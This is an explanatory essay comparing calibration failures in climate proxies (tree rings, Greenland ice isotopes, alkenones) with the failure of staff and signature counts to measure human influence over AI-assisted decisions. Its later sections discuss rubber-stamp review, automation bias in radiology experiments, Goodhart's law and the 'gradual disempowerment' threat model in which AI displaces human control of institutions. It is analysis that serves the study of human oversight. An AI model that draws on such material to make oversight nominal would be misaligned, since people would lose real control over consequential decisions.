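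Very narrow rings may explain part of the difference. In the winter and spring of 1902–1903, widespread damage to pine canopies left the trees with extremely narrow rings for several years. The cell measurements still followed summer temperature, but the X-ray values made those summers look too cold, because X-ray equipment can't resolve such thin bands of dense wood.

Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that better measurement alone can't easily explain such a large difference, and the two records don't use exactly the same trees. They also cite the cell record's agreement with 11 climate-model simulations as support. That agreement is encouraging, but researchers who use models to choose between tree-ring records can't then use the chosen record to test those models independently.

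Hemispheric and global reconstructions regularly include the X-ray record, so if its medieval values are too high, theirs probably are too. A conference abstract by the same group, *Fennoscandian AND Yamalian tree-ring anatomy shows a warmer modern than medieval climate* (2024), reports that cell measurements from larches on Siberia's Yamal Peninsula confirm the result.

In Alaska, Edwards and colleagues found a similar effect in cell measurements of Firth River spruces. Their finest measurements gave an average midsummer temperature of 7.3 °C for 1150–1850. When they averaged the same cells over wider bands to imitate conventional density measurements, they got 8.5 °C, close to the 8.7 °C from an older density record at the site. Measurement resolution therefore seems to explain most of the difference from the older record.

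This resembles the calibration error in the invented case. Edwards and colleagues calibrated on 1950–2021, and the coarse series tracked slow temperature changes less well in those years. If a series doesn't reflect part of the warming during calibration, its estimates for earlier centuries are too warm.

The Alaskan record can't establish how warm the medieval period was. It begins only in 1150, and Edwards and colleagues advise caution with data from before 1200 because the records from individual trees match poorly. But researchers can remeasure old wood to correct the part of the mismatch that arises in the laboratory.

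## Calibration failures in ice cores and ocean sediments

Researchers have also had to revise the calibration of other proxies. For many years they converted oxygen isotope ratios in Greenland ice to temperatures using a slope that made the ice-age cooling there look about half as large as it was. The temperature index based on alkenones, molecules made by certain marine algae, stops rising in very warm water. Neither proxy depends on tree growth, so a failure they share with tree rings probably affects proxies in general.

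### Oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice

A small share of water molecules contain oxygen-18, which is heavier than the common oxygen-16. The heavy molecules condense more readily, so moist air loses them faster as it cools on its way to Greenland. Snow in the coldest places therefore contains the fewest. Laboratories report the ratio of oxygen-18 to oxygen-16 as δ¹⁸O, its relative difference from the ratio in ocean water in parts per thousand (‰).

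Researchers calibrated δ¹⁸O against temperature by comparing sites. Across Greenland today, δ¹⁸O falls by 0.67‰ for each degree that temperature drops between sites. They assumed that the same slope applied to a single site as its climate changed. Jouzel, Hoffmann and colleagues explain in *Water isotopes in precipitation* that the slope over time is hard to measure because few sites have long records of both isotopes and temperature.

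The assumption seemed reasonable because simple models of cooling air reproduce today's geographical pattern. About three decades of European measurements also gave a slope over time of roughly 0.6‰ per degree, close to the slope between European stations.

Borehole temperatures provide a separate check because heat moves so slowly through ice that the deep ice is still colder than it would be if there had been no ice age. *Temperature, accumulation, and ice sheet elevation in central Greenland* (Cuffey and Clow, 1997) describes how researchers used temperatures from a hole 3,054 m deep. They converted the δ¹⁸O record to temperatures with a trial slope, calculated how those temperatures would have spread down through the ice over 100,000 years, and adjusted the slope until the results best matched the measured temperatures. For the time before 8,000 years ago, the best fit was 3.05 °C per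 1‰, or 0.33‰ per degree.

Ice-age snow in central Greenland had a δ¹⁸O about 6–8‰ lower than today's. For a drop of 7‰, the two slopes give very different amounts of cooling:

- slope between places: 7 / 0.67 = 10.4 °C
- slope from the borehole: 7 / 0.33 = 21.2 °C

In *Large arctic temperature change at the Wisconsin-Holocene glacial transition*, Cuffey, Clow and colleagues (1995) concluded that the coldest periods were probably 21 °C colder than today. In *Impact of precipitation seasonality changes on isotopic signals in polar ice cores*, Krinner and Werner (2003) note that a method based on gas trapped in the ice also gives a difference of about 20 °C.

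Data from recent centuries had shown little sign of the error. An earlier borehole study by Cuffey, Alley and colleagues relied mostly on temperature changes of the last several centuries, and its calibration seemed to agree with the slope found by comparing different places.

One weakness of the borehole method is that it takes the shape of the temperature history from the isotopes and adjusts only its size. Jouzel and colleagues report that a different analysis, which tries many possible histories, also gave a slope of about 0.3‰ per degree. Neither method can show brief events in the distant past, because heat spreading through the ice has blurred them.

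### Snowfall season and moisture source

Isotopes enter the ice only when snow falls, so δ¹⁸O reflects the temperature during snowfall. If winters become very dry, the ice contains mostly summer snow, and the annual average looks too warm. The table shows an invented example with numbers chosen to resemble Greenland's.

| | Today | Ice age | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer half-year | −15 °C | −35 °C | −20 °C |
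| Winter half-year | −45 °C | −65 °C | −20 °C |
| Annual mean | −30 °C | −50 °C | −20 °C |
| Share of snow that falls in summer | 1/2 | 5/6 | |
| Average weighted by snowfall | −30 °C | −40 °C | −10 °C |

If δ¹⁸O follows the snow-weighted average temperature at 0.67‰ per °C, it drops by 6.7‰. A researcher who applies the same slope will infer 10 °C of cooling. This is correct for the temperature at which the snow fell, but it is only half the true change in the annual mean, which the researcher wanted to measure.

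Werner, Mikolajewicz and colleagues (2000), in *Borehole versus isotope temperatures on Greenland*, found this effect in a climate model that tracks isotopes. In the simulated ice age, each winter month brought less than 1 mm of precipitation. The slope between isotopes and temperature was 0.23‰ per degree over time, compared with 0.58‰ per degree between places in today's climate. When they weighted temperatures by snowfall, the slopes became 0.41‰ and 0.53‰, closing about two-thirds of the gap.

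The model simulated an ice-age drop in δ¹⁸O of only 3.7‰, much smaller than the measured drop, so its exact slopes are doubtful. But eight of the 13 models in a comparison project also showed a change in the snowfall season.

In an extreme case, a cooling could leave no trace in the isotopes. He, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Abrupt Heinrich Stadial 1 cooling missing in Greenland oxygen isotopes*, simulated an event about 18,000 years ago in which Greenland cooled by about 6 °C as sea ice spread. Colder conditions lowered the δ¹⁸O of the snow by about 6‰, but the loss of winter snowfall raised the annual average by about the same amount. Real ice cores also show almost no change at that time.

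The source of the moisture matters too. Jouzel and colleagues quote a formula for Antarctic snow:

Δδ¹⁸O = 1.1·ΔT_c − 0.55·ΔT_w

Here ΔT_c is the change in the temperature at which the snow forms, and ΔT_w is the change in sea temperature where the water evaporated. A 10 °C fall in the first temperature alone lowers δ¹⁸O by 11‰, while the same fall in both lowers it by only 5.5‰.

In 1997 Boyle proposed that tropical seas 5 °C cooler than today's could explain the Greenland discrepancy, since they would give an apparent slope of 0.37‰ per degree. Werner's group tested this and found an effect in the expected direction, but it was much smaller than the effect of the snowfall season.

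Moisture source may matter more for the ice age's abrupt warmings, which took decades. *The Greenland spatial fingerprint of Dansgaard–Oeschger events in observations and models* (Buizert, Sowers and colleagues, 2024) estimated the size of these warmings from nitrogen isotopes in trapped air. When the surface warms suddenly, the air deeper in the snow stays cold for centuries, and heavy nitrogen collects there.

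In a climate model that traced water vapour, winter sea ice covered part of the North Atlantic during cold phases and cut off a nearby source of vapour rich in oxygen-18. When the ice retreated, this vapour returned and accounted for nearly all of the rise in δ¹⁸O. The loss of sea ice also warmed Greenland, but this local warming wasn't the main cause of the rise. A proxy can therefore track its target because both respond to the same cause, but only while that cause dominates both.

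The problem doesn't affect all polar ice equally. *Magnitude of isotope/temperature scaling for interpretation of central Antarctic ice cores* concludes that the isotope/temperature slope measured between places probably holds over time in central Antarctica. Greenland's snowfall season is more likely to change because Greenland lies beside a highly variable boundary between polar and milder air.

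### Alkenones in warm seas

Alkenones sink to the seafloor, where they can survive for millions of years. The algae make some with two double bonds and some with three, and the share with two rises as the water warms. The usual index, UK′37, is that share among alkenones with 37 carbon atoms:

UK′37 = C37:2 / (C37:2 + C37:3)

C37:2 and C37:3 are the amounts of the forms with two and three double bonds. The index reaches its maximum of 1 when no measurable amount of the form with three double bonds remains.

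Müller, Kirst and colleagues (1998), in *Alkenones and SST of surface sediments (Appendix)*, calibrated the index with surface sediments from 370 sites, where annual mean sea-surface temperatures ranged from 0 to 29 °C. Like the original Greenland calibration, theirs compares places. The line is:

UK′37 = 0.033·T + 0.044

An index of 0.70 therefore means 19.9 °C, and the line reaches 1 at 29.0 °C. Water at 32 °C would also give an index of 1, so a researcher would estimate 29 °C, which is 3 °C too low.

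In *BAYSPLINE*, Tierney and Tingley (2018) used more than 1,300 sediment measurements and found that the response weakens even below that limit, starting at about 24 °C. Its slope falls by nearly half as the index approaches 1. If the slope is half that of Müller's line, 2 °C of real warming raises the index by 0.033, which the line converts to 1 °C.

Müller's line nevertheless explains about 96 percent of the variation in the index across its sites. A good fit over a 29 °C range can hide a poor fit over the warmest five degrees, which are the ones that matter for past warm periods.

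Tierney and Tingley replaced the straight line with a curve that flattens at the top. This corrects the average error but makes the estimates less precise. Where the curve is half as steep as the line, an error of 0.01 in the index corresponds to 0.6 °C instead of 0.3 °C. At an index of 1, no formula can give more than a lower limit for the temperature.

Alkenones with 38 carbon atoms extend the range slightly. Novak, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *UK′38ME Expands the linear dynamic range of the alkenone sea surface temperature proxy*, calculated the same kind of ratio for these molecules in 171 surface sediments. The ratio rose almost linearly up to 29.5 °C, the warmest water they sampled. Their line for all the samples, 0.031·T + 0.056, reaches the maximum ratio of 1 at about 30.5 °C, so the index still has a limit. Its main benefit is that it remains sensitive between 24 and 29 °C.

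### Four ways a calibration fails

Together, the three proxies show four kinds of failure, which can occur in combination.

| What goes wrong | Example | Sign in the data | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another factor becomes limiting | Alaskan spruces short of water | Errors vary with the other factor | Separate records of that factor, such as rainfall |
| Conditions leave the calibrated range | Alkenones in very warm water | Values crowd towards a limit, and estimates fall further short as the target rises | A proxy with a higher limit, or readings from hotter conditions |
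| Researchers choose the wrong target | Greenland isotopes used for annual temperature | The proxy fits another season or weighting better, or shows nothing unusual | A direct measurement of the intended target, such as borehole temperature |
| Processing removes the signal | A separate curve fitted to each tree | Fast changes agree but slow ones are missing, and the trend depends on the method | Unprocessed measurements, and tests with a known trend added |

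When a factor other than temperature becomes limiting, its effect on the data depends on how it varies. Drought weakens the year-to-year agreement between tree rings and temperature, while a slow decline in sunlight can leave it intact.

Greenland gets more snow in warm periods than in ice ages, and some researchers used this relation between snowfall and temperature to estimate temperatures in recent millennia. But when Cuffey and Clow smoothed both records over about 1,000 years, they found a correlation of −0.79 for the past 6,500 years, meaning that warmer periods tended to have less snow. They think storm paths controlled snowfall in these millennia. Their temperatures come from calibrated isotopes, so the correlation depends on that calibration, but it gives no support for estimating temperature from snowfall.

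**Conditions leave the calibrated range.** A proxy's limit is easiest to recognise when it follows from the proxy's definition, as with a ratio that can't exceed 1. Tree growth has no fixed maximum, so its limit is harder to spot. In both cases, more samples from the same conditions won't help. Researchers need another kind of evidence, such as the magnesium content of tiny fossil shells for ancient seas. Novak and colleagues caution that the other ocean proxies have complications too, including the depth at which the organisms lived.

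Choosing the wrong calibration target is the hardest failure to see in the proxy itself. Greenland's δ¹⁸O record looked plausible, and nothing in it showed that the temperature scale was wrong by a factor of two. Where thermometer readings exist, researchers can check the target by comparing the proxy with readings from different months, as they did for trees in the Rocky Mountains.

Alkenones can have this problem too. Tierney and Tingley found strong evidence that in the North Atlantic, North Pacific and Mediterranean the alkenone index reflects temperatures in the season when the algae grow. Müller's group had found no such effect in the eastern South Atlantic, where weighting temperatures by algal growth hardly changed the calibration. The right temperature to calibrate against can therefore differ between oceans.

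Even the borehole measures only the temperature at the surface of the ice. Cuffey and Clow roughly estimated that a stronger layer of cold air near the ground may have caused as much as 6 °C of the ice-age cooling there, in which case the atmosphere above cooled less.

**Processing removes the signal.** Of the three proxies, only tree rings need detrending for age, so this failure mainly concerns them. It is also the easiest to repair, because researchers can reprocess the original measurements.

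If a tree-ring record follows each warm and cool summer but misses a long warming, the cause could be detrending, a poorly chosen season or a slow change in another factor. It makes sense to try other detrending methods first, since this needs no new data, and then other months. If the record still misses the warming, that is better evidence that the trees' response changed.

A check must also be independent of the assumption it tests. He and colleagues point out that most Greenland reconstructions use boreholes or trapped gas to set the size of temperature changes but take their timing from δ¹⁸O. Such a reconstruction can correct a cooling that appears too small in the isotopes, but it can't reveal one that left no isotopic trace. For the event 18,000 years ago, the group therefore cites sea temperatures off Iberia and cave deposits in China, which did change at about that time. These records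 support a wider climate shift, but neither measures how much Greenland cooled.

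## What staffing and signature counts measure

Staff and signature counts are proxies for human influence, meaning how much outcomes would differ if people had judged differently. Nobody can observe influence directly, because each decision happens only once. The counts track influence only while a certain condition holds, as is also true of ring width as a proxy for temperature in cold forests.

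### Influence, presence and authority

A loan officer may spend eight hours a day at her desk, read every application, have the power to refuse any of them and be legally liable for mistakes. But if she would approve whatever an AI system recommended, the bank would make the same loans without her. The person who wrote the bank's lending rules may affect every loan without reviewing any applications.

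*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) similarly distinguishes role responsibility, the duties a person must answer for, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. The two can differ when the person lacks the authority to act, when the system is too opaque to control, or when the person has full authority but rarely has a reason to depart from the machine's suggestions.

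The law may still hold that person fully liable, so liability is weak evidence of influence. Some researchers call people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame when a system fails.

### Why the counts once worked

In an office without AI, twenty caseworkers can issue only as many permits as they can investigate and write up, so the number of permits roughly follows the amount of human judgment that went into them.

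Even a signature that nobody took seriously was a fair sign that people had shaped the decision. Suppose a director signed forty permits a day without reading them. The signatures were a poor guide to the director's influence, but a caseworker had still visited each site and a supervisor had corrected each draft.

If AI does the caseworker's and the supervisor's work, the director can still sign forty permits a day, and the signatures will look the same even though people no longer do the work behind them. This is a change of limiting factor, which is also one of the four ways a climate calibration fails.

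Headcounts can overstate or understate human influence. Contracts or legal requirements may lead an office to keep staff whose judgment no longer matters. Another office may replace twenty staff with three people who set the AI system's goals and have more influence than the twenty had.

### A model of influence per signature

A simple model gives the chance that a reviewer's signature comes with a changed outcome:

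influence per signature = q × d × c

- q is the chance that the reviewer's own judgment would differ from the draft.
- d is the chance that, in such a case, the reviewer looks closely enough to form that judgment.
- c is the chance that the resulting objection changes the outcome.

The table compares two hypothetical offices, one where people write the drafts and one where AI writes ten times as many.

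| | Human drafts | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Files signed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| q | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| d | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of outcomes changed | 16.2% | 0.5% |
| Outcomes changed | 162 | 50 |
| Files where the reviewer would disagree | 200 | 1,000 |
| Disagreements that change nothing | 38 | 950 |

Signatures rise tenfold, while the number of changed outcomes falls by more than two-thirds. Most of the fall comes from d, which drops to a ninth. Such a drop is plausible because, if the reviewers have 20,000 minutes in both offices, they can spend 20 minutes on each file in the first but only two in the second.

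The model multiplies averages, so it matters which AI drafts reviewers choose to read. If they read only a tenth but choose well, that tenth might contain half of the drafts they would disagree with. Then d is 0.5, and 250 outcomes change instead of 50.

The last two factors resemble conditions that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only with causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to c and excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an office that ignores objections by default. Knowledge and self-control mainly affect d. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which a very dull job can make impossible for a normal person. Intentions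 can affect both d and c, since a reviewer who doesn't care may neither look nor object.

Douer and Meyer measure a person's share of influence with information theory:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision, and Y is what the automation contributes, such as a recommendation. H(Z) is the entropy of the decisions, which measures how unpredictable they are, and H(Z | Y) is the unpredictability that remains after learning the recommendation. The human share is zero if knowing the recommendation is always enough to predict the decision, and 100 percent if it doesn't help at all.

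This formula applies to the two offices if the draft is treated as the recommendation. If half the drafts are approvals and half are refusals, and reviewers reverse both kinds equally often, the reviewers' share is 64 percent in the first office and 4.5 percent in the second. These figures are on a different scale from q × d × c, but both measures rank the first office higher. A drawback of the entropy measure is that a reviewer who decided by coin toss would score 100 percent. The simple model avoids this by counting only changes that follow from the reviewer's own judgment.

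### What the model leaves out

The largest omission from staffing and signature counts is influence through rules and goals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for people: in the loop, where they approve each decision; on the loop, where they monitor the system and step in for exceptions; and over the loop, where they set objectives and review overall performance. According to the paper, approving each decision is the strongest form of control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. People over the loop can oversee many cases but detect harm to individuals late.

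Suppose the head of the second office changes the income limit in the AI system's instructions, and the change reverses 600 of the 10,000 decisions. One person has then changed twelve times as many outcomes as all the reviewers combined, without adding to the signature count.

The model also leaves out the influence of the people who write the drafts. In the first office, human judgment shaped all 1,000 files before the reviewer saw them, so 16.2 percent greatly understates human influence there. In the second office, no caseworker's judgment went into the drafts.

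A reviewer can also have influence without changing a draft, because a caseworker who expects a careful review may write a better one. Reviewers can similarly influence later AI drafts if engineers use their corrections to adjust the system. A single correction could then affect thousands of files.

The model counts every file equally, although one reversed deportation may matter more than fifty reworded parking permits. It also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes override accurate or fair outputs.

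Staffing and signature counts cover only people inside the office. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that it also matters whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. An office could have careful reviewers and still give applicants no way to be heard.

### Institutions that depend on people

The argument about permits extends to whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to function.

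Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more for states. A government that needs taxes, soldiers and educated workers has to keep its population fairly productive and cooperative. Even a dictatorship needs human guards, who can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and can become less responsive to their citizens.

The argument is that AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work in most roles, and companies and states that keep people in those roles lose ground to those that don't. As institutions stop needing people, they lose a reason to serve them. People's deliberate control over institutions weakens too, because strikes and boycotts have less effect. None of this requires an AI system to seek power.

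Kulveit and colleagues describe a state where politicians still formally make the decisions but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections and oversight boards would continue, so counts of votes, officials and signatures could look normal.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes other measures, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. It acknowledges that researchers often have no external reference point for such measures. Tree-ring researchers, by contrast, can calibrate their proxies against thermometer records. The paper also leaves open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

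*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, raises several objections:

- **Ownership.** People would lose their wages but still own capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned.
- **Who loses.** If AI systems do what their owners want, the people who control leading companies and states would keep their power. The likely result is therefore a concentration of power in a few hands, not the disempowerment of everyone.
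- **Whether it is bad.** People can be selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement.
- **Time to respond.** A gradual problem gives people a chance to notice it and act.

The critic thinks scenarios where the technical problem of aligning AI is solved but everyone still loses power are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic finds one version sketched in the notes more convincing than expected. In it, people adopt beliefs that justify handing over control because doing so gives them an advantage over others.

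Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so a society is unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious conflict.

These objections weaken the prediction that all of humanity will lose control, but they don't make staffing and signature counts a better measure of human influence. The critic who stresses ownership also expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making. If so, people would exert influence through capital, law and the goals they give to AI systems, none of which a count of staff or signatures would measure.

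Formal power can also outlast real power, with or without AI. British monarchs still give their assent to every act of Parliament, and none has refused since 1708. A count of royal assents would therefore show no loss of power. But the monarchy lost much of its power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time. This supports Jedlička's point that large shifts of power tend to provoke open conflict.

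### When people respond to the measure

The failures described so far could happen without anyone intending to affect the counts, as with a tree-ring record. Counts of human activity can also fail because the people being measured can change their behaviour to influence the count.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something, which became known as Goodhart's law. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates it with wedding rings. April ring sales may predict the number of June weddings, and perhaps births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The original correlation was real, but it depended on the customs and policies in force when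 the data were collected. Estimates of past climate similarly assume that a correlation holds outside the period in which it was measured.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Mechanism | How the relation fails | Example with signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for noise | The office with the most signatures per decision may simply have a habit of signing |
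| Extremal | The measure moves into a range where the old relation doesn't hold | One reviewer signs thousands of files a day |
| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without changing the goal | A law requires a signature on every file |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals responds to the measure | A company hires people to sign without reading |

Climate proxies can suffer something like extremal Goodhart failure, since warming can push them outside their calibrated range. They can't suffer the adversarial kind, because a larch doesn't change the density of its wood in response to a researcher's plan to measure it. Signature counts can, because a company that expects a regulator to count signatures can produce more of them.

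The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly warned in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff gave quick, ineffective interviews. When it rated them by job placements, they concentrated on the easiest cases. In some police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some they probably hadn't committed.

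Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal. He also wrote that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures, despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right, because votes had long determined who got jobs, money and power, while until recently the census had hardly affected political decisions.

A rule that a named person must approve every AI decision would create this kind of pressure. The easiest way to comply is to collect more signatures and let d fall. Once every file has a signature, the count also can't be used to tell careful offices from careless ones, because it is the same for both.

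A target for the override rate, the share of proposed decisions that reviewers change, wouldn't solve the problem. If a regulator expected reviewers to change at least 5 percent of files, the second office could meet the target by rewording 500 drafts without changing any outcome.

Measures tend to fail under pressure, as Goodhart's law describes, but they don't always. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites mathematical work in which the law holds only in some cases, depending on how common extreme values are in the goal and in the gap between the goal and the measure.

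### Better drafts or weaker review

A low override rate may only mean that the drafts have improved. If AI makes fewer mistakes than a caseworker, reviewers should change fewer files, and a fall in overrides would be good news.

Better drafts lower q in the model, but halving q in the example while leaving d and c at 0.9 would still give an override rate of 8.1 percent, or 810 changed files out of 10,000. The rest of the fall to 50 comes from weaker review.

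An outside observer who sees only the override rate can't make this calculation. Two offices, each with 10,000 files and an override rate of 0.5 percent, could be in very different condition:

| | Excellent drafts, careful review | Fair drafts, hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.0062 | 0.1 |
| d × c | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Outcomes changed | 50 | 50 |
| Disagreements that change nothing | 12 | 950 |

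Reviewers in the careful office rarely disagree with a draft, but when they do, they usually prevail. If the drafts got worse, these reviewers would stop most of the bad ones. Outcomes still depend on their judgment, and the override rate understates their influence. In the hurried office, most bad drafts already get through.

Good automation can also reduce a careful person's share of influence. Douer and Meyer modelled an operator who has the final say over an automated weapon, knows how accurate it is, and optimally combines its classification with separate information. Because deferring to the machine was rational, the operator's share fell below 20 percent when the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and approached zero when it was over three times as good.

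The result changed when the operator and the designers disagreed about which mistakes were worse. With automation three times as good as the operator, the human share was less than 10 percent if the operator and designers had similar priorities, but 40–50 percent if their priorities differed greatly. Better drafts therefore explain a low override rate more convincingly where everyone agrees on what a good decision is, as in reading a meter, than where values differ, as in granting parole.

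These figures are a best case because the model assumes a perfectly rational operator with an independent source of information, and a system that doesn't change over time. Many reviewers see only what the AI system shows them, which would reduce their share further.

The draft can also change the reviewer's mind. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* points out that a system can shift a person's attention and confidence while formal responsibility stays with that person. A reviewer who reads the AI's conclusion first may agree with it even if they would have reached a different one alone. Agreement then rises even though the drafts are no better, so q has to refer to the judgment a reviewer would form without seeing the draft.

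Asking reviewers how much they contribute is not a reliable substitute, because people's sense of their own contribution can differ from the contribution observed in their behaviour. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) therefore treats the two as separate quantities.

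## Evidence that human sign-off can lose its influence

People signed documents without reading them long before AI could write them. Court testimony, company records and official investigations describe several large cases, but most of this evidence shows only how fast people signed, so the signers' influence has to be inferred. Experiments can measure influence directly by giving reviewers wrong advice from a machine and recording whether they follow it.

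### Cases from before generative AI

After the US housing market collapsed, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and handle defaults, had more foreclosures than their staff could process. In many states, a servicer had to go to court to take a home, and it supported its claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the debt. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *November Oversight Report* (2010) describes testimony from a GMAC Mortgage signing officer who signed 400 documents a day. In at least some cases, the officer hadn't read the affidavit and no notary was present. The officer said this was in line with company policy.

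Signing 400 documents in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each. That pace suggests haste, and the testimony establishes that some of the signatures involved no judgment. But neither shows how many foreclosures a careful signer would have stopped.

The Federal Reserve and three other federal regulators came closer to answering that question. In late 2010 they examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 servicers and interviewed staff. Signers often hadn't checked the documents, and many affidavits were inaccurate. But the borrowers in these files were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had the paperwork to prove their right to foreclose. A limited number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in 2011 that the regulators had not found widespread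 cases of this kind.

Careful signers would therefore have corrected many documents but probably stopped few foreclosures, while signers who didn't read the files couldn't have stopped any. The regulators couldn't estimate how many foreclosures were wrongful, because their sample was small and they didn't check each loan's full payment history. They could have missed a payment credited to the wrong account, for instance, which a signer who really knew the loan might have caught.

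In 2023 ProPublica reported on a similar practice at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to company records and former employees, Cigna's software compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses that justified it. Doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

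Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. That the doctors lacked influence is an inference from their speed and from former employees' accounts, but a strong one, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

The people who edited the list had much more influence. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test for which it had until then paid every claim without review. Officials estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they went ahead. Doctors would have gone from signing none of these claims to signing thousands, without using their judgment any more than before.

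Patients could appeal, which would bring a person back into the decision, but Cigna expected only 5 percent to do so. In one case that ProPublica followed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial of a $350 blood test. An outside reviewer then overturned it, seven months after the test.

A signature can also stop indicating that a person was involved. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, received more than 22 million public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that New York's attorney general had found nearly 18 million of them to be fake.

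Fake comments to the FCC came from both sides. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, at about 50 cents each. One 19-year-old submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal, and an unknown source submitted another 1.6 million against it. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that the industry group's contractors were supposed to recruit real people with offers such as gift cards, but instead used consumers' names without their consent. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

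The investigation counted fake comments but didn't measure their effect. The FCC repealed the rules, but it might have done so without them. Internal documents describe the campaign's aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", which suggests the organisers wanted the comments to justify a decision they already expected.

### Messages sent through an AI platform

A similar dispute in California in 2025 involved AI. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* article, reports that the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 messages opposing a plan to put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an item. The messages came through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI help with writing letters, although it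 isn't clear how the campaign used AI.

Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. Five replies are too few to estimate the share of false messages, which could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent even if the people who replied were typical. The consultant behind the campaign said it had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns.

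The agency's board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. Insiders thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the vote, but this is also an inference. About 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the plan, and a federal prosecutor had warned that bans or penalties on gas appliances would face a legal challenge. If the insiders are right, the number of messages affected the outcome, even though some of the people named on them had expressed no view.

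### Reviewers given wrong advice

Medical experiments give some of the clearest measurements of influence, because researchers know the right answer and control what advice the doctor sees. The best-known experiment predates most medical use of large language models, the AI systems that generate text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

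*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) made a more direct comparison. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI findings and once without. Some of the AI findings were false alarms. The table shows how readers in both studies responded to wrong advice.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice → wrong advice | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false alarm from AI |
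|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare cases with right and wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. The aneurysm study compared readings of the same scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called a scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. The false alarms therefore removed almost two-thirds of the judgments that would have contradicted them.

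The false alarms didn't affect the very experienced readers, but there were only three of them, so a larger study might find an effect. In the mammogram study, the most experienced group's accuracy still fell by more than a third. Both studies suggest that experience offers some protection, but a count of signatures can't reflect this because a novice's signature counts the same as an expert's.

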